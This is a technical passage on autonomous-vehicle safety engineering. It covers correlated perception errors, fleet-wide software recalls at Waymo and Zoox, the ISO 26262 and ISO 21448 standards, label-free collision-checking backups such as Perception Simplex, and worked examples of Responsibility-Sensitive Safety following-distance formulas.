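If each network is wrong on 1% of images, independent errors would coincide on about 1 image in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.60, they coincide on about 60. When errors are rare, the rate of shared errors is close to ρ × p, so the correlation plays the same role as β in the beta-factor model. A correlation of 0.60 is twelve times the 5% in the earlier example.

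These were simple academic tasks, and the result may not carry over to road scenes or to errors as rare as one in 10,000. Special training to reduce the correlation brought its average down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, worked better. Even then, the groups fell well short of what independent networks would achieve.

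Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for groups of object detectors, which they tried out in a driving simulator. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. In one of their examples, an image contains a person that both detectors find, a bike that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. (The full definitions also count false detections and average the result over many images.)

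The reliability of the group must lie between those two numbers, however the detectors vote. No voting rule can correct the error on the dog. The measures therefore separate errors that a better voting rule could fix from errors that require a different detector.

Voting can make a misclassification worse. In the schemes that Nagao and Machida describe, two boxes count as votes for the same object only if they overlap and have the same label. Suppose three detectors all put a box in the right place around a person pushing a bicycle, but label it "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle". No label has two votes, so a majority rule discards all three boxes, and the combined system reports nothing there even though every detector found the person. A designer could avoid this by having the detectors vote first on whether something is there and then on what it is.

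### One flaw in a whole fleet

Cars in a robotaxi fleet generally run the same software, so they share its flaws. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

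Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes two collisions with a towed pickup to the pickup's persistent angle to the tow truck, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one. As in the Cruise bus collision, the error was in the predicted path, and Waymo does not report that the software misclassified the pickup.

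Two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup within minutes of each other. This would have been a remarkable coincidence for two human drivers, but the Waymo cars ran the same software, so the second collision was close to a repeat of the first. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, covers 444 vehicles and estimates that 100% had the defect, meaning that every vehicle ran the affected software. Any one of them was still very unlikely to meet a badly towed pickup.

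Zoox, the maker of a robotaxi without a steering wheel, issued a similar recall in July 2026. On 20 June, one of its vehicles, carrying no passengers, drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and that emergency workers had not closed off with cones. It then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles, again with an estimated 100% defective. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), that was every robotaxi Zoox owned.

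Zoox found only one event of this kind, and nobody was injured. But the cars in a fleet can't serve as backups for one another, and smoke from one fire can cross the paths of several of them. According to The Next Web, Zoox also has a separate collision checker with its own perception, but the recall report does not describe its role in the event.

The largest of these recalls covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system as affected, so newer sensors did not prevent a flaw in how the car responded to what it had detected.

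Shared software makes repairs quick. Waymo updated all 444 cars within about a month of the Phoenix collisions, and Zoox released a fix to its fleet 25 days after the fire. No regulator could correct a mistaken habit in thousands of human drivers at that speed. But until someone discovers the flaw, every car in the fleet has it.

### Two standards for two kinds of problem

The car industry divides these problems between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that breaks at an unpredictable moment, from systematic failures, which come from design or manufacturing errors and recur whenever the same conditions occur. The Ariane failure was systematic by this definition.

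In ISO 26262, a single-point fault is a hardware fault that leads directly to a dangerous outcome and that no safety mechanism covers. This is narrower than the general meaning of "single-point failure", which includes errors in software. The standard's measure of how well a design protects against such faults is based on the failure rates of hardware parts. Those rates don't include wrong labels from a working computer, so a car could score over 99% on this measure even if a single wrong label could cause a collision.

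ISO 21448 fills this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as designed but whose design or performance is inadequate for some situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perception module that fails to identify objects correctly under certain conditions, with no fault in the hardware or software.

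Most misclassification is of this kind. The network multiplies and adds exactly as its developers programmed it to, and the result is wrong because the training data, the list of labels or the sensor's resolution was not good enough. But a wrong label can have other causes, and these determine which standard applies:

| Cause of a wrong label | Kind of problem | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes one of the network's stored numbers | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
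| A programmer swaps the codes for "pedestrian" and "bicycle" | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| The training images include few people pushing bicycles | Insufficient performance | ISO 21448 |
| The list of labels has no suitable category | Insufficient specification | ISO 21448 |

The distinction affects the remedy. A second identical computer protects against only one problem in the table, the memory fault. A second classifier trained on the same data and labels would probably share the last two problems, even if another team wrote its code.

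It also affects how much attention a component gets. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. Hazards with the highest combined ratings get the strictest requirements, called ASIL D, while those with the lowest are classed as QM (quality management), which requires no special safety measures.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They considered what would happen if it switched on where it shouldn't. The hazard was given a low rating, QM (quality management), because the driver remained responsible for the car and was expected to be watching the road. When they assessed the same feature for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and needed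 further analysis.

### Was Tempe a single-point failure?

Uber relied on a person in the same way. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) support the view that the perception error led directly to the crash. They survey four fatal crashes, including one, evidently Tempe, in which the perception system ignored a pedestrian after her classification changed. In the other three, the software failed to detect a truck, a white trailer and a crash barrier, respectively. Bansal and colleagues use this pattern to argue for a separate safety layer, but they add that the survey entries describe how each system responded and don't necessarily identify the cause.

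Those who hold the opposing view follow the NTSB's findings on the operator and Uber's safety culture, and treat the wrong label as one event among many. Elaine Herzberg might have lived if Volvo's emergency braking had been on, if a second operator had been in the car, or if Uber had supervised its one operator more closely.

Each side is right about a different part of the system. The crash was a single-point failure within the automation because, once the software had predicted the wrong path, no other automatic mechanism could correct it in time. The car as a whole had one more safeguard, the operator, so the crash required both a software error and an operator looking away.

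That safeguard was limited, because the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. If a dangerous software error occurs once in 10,000 demands, at a moment unrelated to where the operator is looking, it will coincide with the operator looking down about once in 29,000 demands. Two independent channels that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. The estimate for the operator is rough, because one who glances down briefly might still react in time, and one who looks ahead might not.

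The two failures were not fully independent either. Because of automation complacency, improving the software can make the operator a worse backup. If Uber had halved its rate of dangerous errors and its operators had become twice as likely to miss one, the risk would not have changed.

The missing safeguards also had a shared cause, since Uber's management was responsible for all of them. In the beta-factor model, a common cause disables several channels at once, whereas Uber had weakened or removed its safeguards one by one before the trip began. The NTSB's emphasis on safety management is therefore compatible with calling the crash a single-point failure, because it explains why so few safeguards remained to stop a single software error from causing a crash.

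If Volvo's emergency braking had been on, the same wrong label would probably not have led to a fatal collision unless that system, which had its own radar and software, had also failed. The two systems would still not have been fully independent, because both had to detect the same person on the same dark road.

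## Collision checks that do not need to know what the object is

A second classifier may well repeat the first one's wrong label. A label-free check avoids this problem by testing only whether something is in the car's way. It needs the object's position, size and motion, but not its category, because the car has to stop for a person, a bicycle or a fallen ladder alike.

### Why labels drop out of the problem

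Bansal and colleagues, who built a backup of this kind called Perception Simplex, give a short mathematical argument for leaving labels out. They treat driving as a reach-avoid problem, in which the car must reach a destination within a fixed number of time steps without entering an obstacle on the way. Each obstacle is a set of positions. With two obstacles, the car must meet two conditions at every step before it arrives:

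(position is outside obstacle 1) and (position is outside obstacle 2)

A single condition has the same meaning:

position is outside the union of obstacles 1 and 2

The union is all the ground that either obstacle covers, and the same step works for any number of obstacles. A planner can use the union to check whether a path is free of collisions without separating the obstacles or identifying them. If a person is pushing a bicycle, the calculation is the same whether the patch of road they cover is classified as a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects.

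The argument is sound, but it assumes that the planner knows the union at every step, including future ones. That is easy for a parked van, but the car has to forecast where a walking person will be, and designers use labels largely to improve such forecasts. Labels add nothing once the car knows where every obstacle will be, but it may need them to find that out.

Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help a car track objects and plan manoeuvres, but argue that avoiding a collision does not require them. Without labels, a car would lose details that Zoox's main driving system uses to predict movement. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, that system forecasts up to about 8 seconds ahead, and its input can record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, because people holding phones tend to behave differently. A label-free check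 can work without such details mainly because it looks only as far ahead as the car needs to stop, usually two or three seconds. An object's current speed and direction predict its movement much better over that time than over eight seconds.

### From lidar points to the brakes

A simple label-free check could work like this:

1. Remove the lidar points that lie on the road surface.
2. Group the remaining points into clusters of close neighbours.
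3. Compare each cluster's position with earlier scans to estimate its speed and direction.
4. Project the strip of road that the car will cover in the time it needs to stop.
5. Test whether any cluster will be in that strip when the car gets there.
6. If so, brake.

Perception Simplex removes the ground with a published algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. In any one direction, the beams strike the road further and further away until one of them strikes an object. For each pair of neighbouring points, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between them:

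slope angle = arctan(height difference / horizontal distance)

The angle is close to 0° on a flat road and close to 90° on an upright surface. If the angle changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm treats the point and every point above it in that direction as part of an obstacle.

Suppose a lidar 2.18 metres above the road scans a person pushing a bicycle 20 metres away. A beam tilted 6.5° below the horizontal hits the road at 19.1 metres. The next beam, tilted 6°, hits the person's ankle 8 centimetres above the road. The line between the two points slopes at about 5°, and a road could be that steep. A third beam, tilted 5.5°, hits the person's leg 25 centimetres above the road. That point is directly above the last one, so the slope jumps to 90° and the algorithm registers an obstacle.

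The person and the bicycle probably form one cluster, because their points are close together. If the algorithm splits them into two clusters, the car still has to avoid both. Perception Simplex then represents each obstacle as a line on the road, drawn through the obstacle's nearest point, that the car must not cross. It ignores height unless the object is completely above the car, like an overhead sign.

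Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the car may brake too late rather than too early. Bansal and colleagues therefore set a strict limit only on overestimates. They also reason that the car need not detect anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has detected, since a car that avoids a wall also avoids the traffic on the other side. This reasoning can fail when the hidden object moves into the car's path, as when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

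### A person who has not yet reached the car's path

In the earlier crossing example, a car travels at 13.4 metres per second towards a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, who will reach the car's path just as the car arrives. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 1.9 seconds and 12.8 metres to stop. When the car is 12.8 metres away, the person is still 1.3 metres outside its path. A check that is limited to objects already in the path detects nothing and lets the car continue.

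Measuring the full extent of the object helps a little. If the bicycle's front wheel is 0.7 metres ahead of the person, it enters the path half a second before the person does. The car then brakes over the last 6.7 metres and reaches the person at about 9 metres per second instead of 13.4.

To avoid the collision, the check needs the person's speed. It can then project the person's movement over the car's stopping time, v/a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration, and compare it with the car's planned movement. At constant speed, the car covers v²/a in that time, which is twice its braking distance. The check therefore detects the conflict when the car is 26 metres away and the person is 2.7 metres from its path. Stopping from there takes a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, or 4.2 if the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds. A main driving system with the right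 label could have started braking gently at 57 metres. The backup brakes later and harder, but still in time, whether the label is "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle".

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what such a check could have done in Tempe. Herzberg was partly in the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 28 metres away. A check that braked for anything anywhere in the lane, at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 19 mph. A check with an accurate speed estimate could have acted about 2.8 seconds before impact, when braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop. Both figures assume full braking as soon as the delay ends, which Uber's jerk limit did not allow. Because such a check has no labels, it would not have discarded her earlier positions when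 her label changed, as Uber's software did.

Estimating speed from a lidar takes time. If scans are a tenth of a second apart, the person moves 14 centimetres between them. At 26 metres, neighbouring beams from the main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset are 6 centimetres apart, so two successive scans give only a rough speed. Several scans give a better estimate, but the car travels another 1.3 metres for each additional scan.

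People also change speed. To allow for this, Bansal and colleagues calculate an existence region, which covers everywhere an object could be at a given moment if it started with its measured speed and never exceeded a certain acceleration. Ignoring any limit on its speed, the region is a circle around the position it would reach at constant velocity:

radius = ½ × maximum acceleration × time²

The table gives the radius at the end of the car's stopping time, again with braking at 7 metres per second squared.

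| Maximum acceleration of the object | Car at 13.4 m/s (stops in 1.9 s) | Car at 20 m/s (stops in 2.9 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.8 m | 4.1 m |
| 3 m/s² | 5.5 m | 12 m |
| 5 m/s² | 9.2 m | 20 m |

Without a label, it is hard to choose the maximum acceleration to assume for an object. With a value high enough for a motorcycle, the car would brake for people who were only waiting well back from the kerb. A low value would not cover a person who suddenly starts to run. A label can therefore be useful even in a calculation designed to work without one. Perception Simplex limits false alarms in another way, by braking only for objects that the main driving system has failed to detect.

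### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Perception Simplex takes its name from the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs a machine in normal conditions and a simple, reliable controller takes over when the complex one threatens to cause harm. A domestic boiler can work the same way. An elaborate program sets the water temperature, and a separate cut-out turns off the burner if the water gets too hot. The cut-out does so little that engineers can check it thoroughly, and it limits the damage that an error in the program can cause.

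Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the architecture in a 1998 article on upgrading control systems while they run. It suits upgrades because new software may contain errors that tests missed, and a trusted controller can stand by in case they appear. Lui Sha, who developed the idea further in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, is one of the researchers behind Perception Simplex.

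The two controllers use different methods and do different amounts of work, unlike the identical units on Ariane 5, so they are less likely to share a programming error. They can still share a sensor or a power supply.

Earlier researchers applied Simplex to the planning and control of automated cars, but a guard that takes its list of objects from the main driving system can't react to an object missing from that list. Perception Simplex adds separate obstacle detection. Its main driving system is Apollo 5.0. Whenever Apollo or the backup updates its detections, the backup goes through the obstacles it has found and asks two questions about each:

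- Has the main driving system also detected it? If so, the backup moves on to the next obstacle.
- Could it collide with the car within the time the car needs to stop? If so, the backup brakes.

The backup only finds obstacles and brakes, so it can't complete the journey, whereas the simple controller in the original Simplex design could replace the complex one. Bansal and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for an algorithm whose behaviour they can work out in advance. Nobody can yet do the same for the large neural networks that detect objects. Proving even simple properties of such a network is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case quickly as networks grow.

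### Working out what the lidar is certain to detect

A detectability model specifies which objects an algorithm will always detect, given the sensor and the distance. In its simplest form, the condition is:

object height ≥ a × distance + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the lidar.

Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright object on a flat road. Let s be the slope of the line from the last road point to the first point on the object. The road's slope is 0° and the slope between the two points on the object is 90°, so the slope changes first by s and then by 90° − s. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. The algorithm therefore can't misclassify an upright object as road if the object is tall enough for two beams to hit it. An object hit by only one beam needs a separate condition on the angle.

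Bansal and colleagues extend the model to sloping surfaces, objects with a gap underneath, changes in the slope of the road and small errors in measured distance. They then apply it to the main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset. Throughout the lidar's 75-metre range, the minimum detectable height for upright surfaces, surfaces sloping at 60° and objects 27 centimetres off the ground stays below half a metre, far less than the height of an adult pushing a bicycle.

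The object must also be wide enough for a beam to strike it. At 75 metres, the minimum width is just under 18 centimetres, and a person is wider than that from any side. A bicycle tube 4 centimetres wide is wide enough only within about 17 metres. Further away, the check may detect the person but only part of the bicycle, and so underestimate how far the two extend.

The model also gives a maximum safe speed. The available distance is the distance at which detection is certain, less a small safety margin, and the car has to stop within it. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed, with a as the deceleration and the delay as the reaction time, gives:

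maximum safe speed = √((a × delay)² + 2 × a × available distance) − a × delay

For their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a coarser lidar with 32 lasers instead of 64. They set the deceleration at 7.5 metres per second squared, the delay at 0.01 seconds and the minimum object height at 0.75 metres. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. These figures imply an available stopping distance of about 21 metres.

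The next table uses the same deceleration to show how the limit depends on distance and delay. The 75-metre row assumes that the Waymo lidar always detects objects within its full range, and the 7.5-metre row uses a tenth of that range.

| Available distance | Limit with 0.01 s delay | Limit with 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m | 10.5 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
| 21 m | 17.7 m/s | 15.7 m/s |
| 75 m | 33.5 m/s | 31.4 m/s |

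A car that relies on this guarantee has to slow down when haze or fog shortens its lidar's range. Bansal and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because they account only for the air's effect on range, and an echo also weakens with distance in clear air.

A regulator would also have to set the minimum height of obstacle that cars must avoid. If the rule covered objects 10 centimetres high instead of 75, detection would be certain only at a shorter distance, so the permitted speed would fall.

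### Tests on recorded scans and in simulation

To test the detection algorithm on real sensor data, Bansal and colleagues chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from the 202 in the validation part of the Waymo Open Dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted separately in each frame. The researchers removed obstacles that were too close to the lidar or posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565.

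The algorithm passed an automatic detection test on 7,402 of these. To pass, it had to cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car and overestimate the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye. They attributed 153 to Waymo's annotation boxes, which were larger than the object or slightly out of place. The remaining 10 were all one vehicle, which the algorithm had split into two boxes over several frames. The researchers concluded that the algorithm had not missed any obstacles.

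This is a good result for such a simple algorithm, but it can't establish a very low failure rate. If all 7,565 obstacles had been independent, zero misses would show with 95% confidence that the algorithm misses fewer than about 1 in 2,500. But the same vehicles appeared in frame after frame, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers also judged the disputed cases themselves, and the test did not count false alarms.

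The simulation tested the whole system. A car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at one of eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and from one of ten starting distances, from 10 to 100 metres. Bansal and colleagues ran every combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs:

- Apollo drove with the backup switched off.
- The car braked from the very start, which gave the best result that braking could achieve.
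- Apollo drove with the backup on, but the researchers deleted the stationary vehicle from the list of objects that Apollo passed to the backup.

At starting speeds below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the backup with the injected fault did exactly as well as a car that braked from the start, but neither could prevent every collision. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop at the assumed deceleration, so braking cannot prevent a collision with a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Above the limit, the backup had more collisions than the car that braked from the start, because it might not detect the vehicle early enough.

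The close match below the limit supports the calculation, but only three of the eight starting speeds were that low, and every run used the same kind of obstacle. The calculation also used a shorter delay than the longest the researchers measured. Detection took 7 milliseconds on average but 38 at worst, and the rest of the backup's processing took up to 10 more. A delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, from 17.7 to 17.4 metres per second, but the measured times exclude waiting for sensor data, and a real car's brakes also take time to respond.

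The backup was much faster than Apollo's object detection, which took 69 milliseconds on average and 129 at worst. However, in a separate run with no injected fault and an obstacle in the next lane, the car braked slightly more often with the backup on.

### What Perception Simplex does not guarantee

The proof covers stationary obstacles and obstacles moving away from the car, so it does not cover a person walking across the road. The backup may well brake for that person, since its test for collision risk accounts for movement, but the speed limit does not guarantee that it will brake in time.

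The guarantee also excludes conditions in which lidar gives poor data. Smoke, dust, fog and rain can block the beams or send back false echoes. Surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent may return nothing usable, and an attacker can create false points by shining a laser at the sensor.

The ground-removal method needs at least one point on the road in front of each obstacle. The Waymo lidar's lowest beam meets the road 6.7 metres away, so detecting closer objects requires additional sensors mounted lower. Perception close to the car can also fail in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect in which a Zoox vehicle that was stopped, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, could set off after losing track of a person lying beside it.

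The proof by Bansal and colleagues covers ground removal, but not the steps that filter out noise and draw boundaries around individual obstacles. The backup they ran also uses those steps, and an error in either could remove a real obstacle.

The backup's most important limit for a mislabelled person is that it first checks whether the main driving system has detected an obstacle and, if so, leaves the obstacle to that system. A person labelled "bicycle" still counts as detected, so Perception Simplex as published would not brake for them, however wrong the forecast was. Uber's software had detected Herzberg in Tempe, so the backup would probably have stayed inactive.

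Bansal and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, and they give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the main driving system fails to detect the deer, the backup brakes. Once the main system detects it, the backup releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because a sudden stop or swerve could cause a worse collision with other traffic. The backup can't compare those outcomes, so it leaves the decision to the main system, which can. This is sensible if the main system has interpreted the situation correctly, but a wrong label can mean that it hasn't.

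Without the first question, the backup would also brake for mislabelled people. But it would brake for many obstacles that the main driving system had already planned to avoid, too, such as a slow car it was about to overtake. A more selective backup would check the main system's plan and intervene only if the plan would lead to a collision.

### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a backup of this second kind in its robotaxi. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company published the framework for its safety case in August 2026, as it began to charge passengers in Las Vegas. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Zoox's own summary, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), describes an extra layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main driving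 system's planned path is safe, and can intervene if it isn't.

The checker examines the car's path instead of comparing two lists of objects, so it could brake for a person whom the main driving system had detected but mislabelled. It would still need to detect the person on its own and recognise that they were about to enter the car's path.

*Collision Avoidance Perception System* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a Zoox patent, describes one way to build such a checker. The checker marks out a corridor around the car's planned path, based on the car's size and speed. It then sorts the sensor data inside the corridor into "ground" and "object", and in some versions does not identify the type of object. The checker can save computing power by looking only at the corridor because the main driving system already monitors everything around the car.

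The checker next estimates the car's stopping distance from its speed, the slope and the grip of the road. It rejects the path if either the nearest object or the furthest point it can identify as ground is closer than that distance. For example, a car that needs 30 metres to stop but can confirm only 20 metres of road would have to change its plan even if no object was visible. Perception Simplex has no equivalent ground check, and treats a direction with no usable points as one with no obstacle. Such a check could help in thick smoke, though a patent doesn't establish that Zoox's robotaxis use it.

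When the checker rejects a path, it can request another one from the planner, switch to an alternative that the planner prepared earlier, or stop the car. These options make the checker less disruptive than a backup that can only brake.

Hills make the sorting harder because a flat-ground model would treat a rising road as an obstacle. Wang and colleagues address this by fitting a smooth curve to the height of the road. They acknowledge that the curve may be inaccurate where sensor points are sparse, as they tend to be far from the car.

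The corridor has the same weakness as the check that looked only for objects already in the path. Someone walking towards the corridor may be outside it until the car is too close to stop. A wider corridor would catch them sooner, but it would also include more people standing safely at the kerb. The patent allows the checker to use an object's velocity, and Zoox's job advertisement *Director Collision Avoidance System* describes a team that includes engineers with experience in prediction. This suggests that the checker in service does more than examine what is in the corridor now.

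Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from September, says the checker's perception combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". The advertisement for a director lists lidar, radar, cameras and long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat, among the checker's inputs. Neural networks and heat sensors may help the checker find people that a geometric lidar algorithm would miss, such as someone in light fog. But a proof like the one for Depth Clustering would not extend to the neural networks. If Zoox trained them on the same recordings as its main driving system, the checker and the main system could also make some of the same mistakes, which would be a common-cause failure.

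Another Zoox advertisement, *Manager, Perception Algorithms*, calls the checker "parallel and complementary" to the main driving system and says it processes raw sensor data. The checker therefore doesn't depend on the main system's detections or labels. It may still depend on the same sensors, in which case a dirty lens or a failed lidar would affect both systems.

Zoox's summary of its safety case gives no figures for the checker, such as how often it intervenes, how many of those interventions are false alarms, or how often it fails to act when the main driving system has planned a path that would cause a collision. The last figure would be the most useful, since the protection that a backup adds depends on how often both systems fail together. Zoox's target for the vehicle as a whole is to be significantly safer than a human driver, but The Next Web points out that the framework neither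 defines "significantly" nor gives the fleet's current level of safety.

The summary does describe a separate set of simulated tests for rare situations, especially those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. To pass, a robotaxi must avoid collisions at least as well as a normal human driver. But these tests apply to the complete vehicle, so a pass doesn't show how many collisions the main driving system avoided by itself and how many the checker prevented.

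## Rules that check the planned path

Zoox's collision checker tests the path the main driving system planned. Other developers have tried to write this kind of test as fixed rules, so that engineers can prove what the rules prevent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a well-known set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

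"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. It estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that society would expect automated cars to have one per billion. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again.

RSS gives a mathematical form to the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. In plain words, it has five rules:

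- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

Under the last rule, a car must try to avoid a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk, even if the pedestrian does not have the right of way.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

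d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

The terms are:

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after responding.
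- b_f is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its starting speed during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
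| Extra travel because it accelerates | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| Smallest safe gap | | 40.4 m |

The rear car covers 40 metres in two seconds. Much of the gap comes from the pessimistic assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, a gap of 12.8 metres would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 65.4 metres, the same as behind a parked car.

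Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Assuming a high value for the front car's braking covers more emergencies, but a very high one would keep traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values because each one determines what a driver may reasonably expect of other people.

### What the formula guarantees

A car that follows the rule will never hit the car ahead from behind, as long as the assumptions hold. While the gap is larger than d, the cars cannot collide. Once the gap shrinks to d, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at b_r or harder. The formula leaves enough room for it to stop even if the front car brakes at b_f. The rear car can stop braking when the gap is safe again, but if it has come to a halt, it must wait for a safe gap before moving off. The same proof applies the next time the gap becomes too small.

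In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate limit for every other road user and obeys the strictest one. This keeps the computation manageable.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the rule in KeYmaera X, a piece of theorem-proving software, and proves that no collision occurs in the direction of travel. It also converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so that researchers can compare the model with simulated driving.

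The guarantee depends on the values in the formula. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner. A rear car that started with the minimum gap and behaved as badly as the formula allows would then hit it at about 6 metres per second. The simple formula also assumes that the front car doesn't reverse.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the drivers around it from swerving into it.

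The planning rules also depend on the hardware and software working without error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat mistakes in perception as a separate problem, so the proof doesn't cover cases where the positions, speeds or labels are wrong.

### Cyclist limits for a pedestrian

A checker that takes its list of objects from the main driving system also takes its labels, and a wrong label can make it apply the wrong limits. Suppose a designer assumes that trucks brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared. If the software mislabels the front car in the example as a truck, the required gap falls from 40.4 metres to 32. The checker would then approve a gap more than 8 metres too short, even though its arithmetic was correct.

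Mislabelling a truck as a car would make the gap longer than necessary. The dangerous errors make the checker underestimate how much an object can move or how hard it can brake.

The same problem arises in the crossing example, where a car at 13.4 metres per second and a person pushing a bicycle at 1.4 will reach the crossing point together. Suppose the checker allows a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 29.1 metres. It makes the car brake when two conditions hold:

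1. The crossing point is within the car's stopping distance.
2. The person could reach the car's path, given the limits for their label.

The limits in this example are invented. A pedestrian may keep walking at the same speed. A cyclist drifting sideways at 1.4 metres per second may continue for half a second but then straightens up, losing sideways speed at 1 metre per second squared. The cyclist can therefore move at most another 1.4 × 0.5 + 1.4²/(2 × 1), or about 1.7 metres, towards the car's path.

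When the car is 29.1 metres from the crossing point, the person is 3 metres from the car's path. With the label "pedestrian", both conditions hold, so the car brakes and stops just short. With the label "cyclist", the person is too far away to meet the second condition, so the checker approves the path until the person is within 1.7 metres of it. By then the car is 16 metres from the crossing point. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it hits the person at about 10 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would still result in an impact at nearly 7 metres per second.

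The measured position and speed are correct throughout, but each time the checker repeats the calculation, it again assumes that the cyclist is about to straighten up. A designer who anticipated this problem could add a rule that drops the assumption once the person has failed to straighten up for, say, half a second. By then, the car would already have lost some of its time to brake.

### Everywhere the person could go

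A checker can calculate every position an object could occupy at a given time, within stated limits on its motion, instead of choosing one likely movement. These positions form the object's reachable set. The circular existence region in Perception Simplex is a simple example. If the car's planned path avoids the reachable set at every moment until the car can stop, no movement within those limits can cause a collision.

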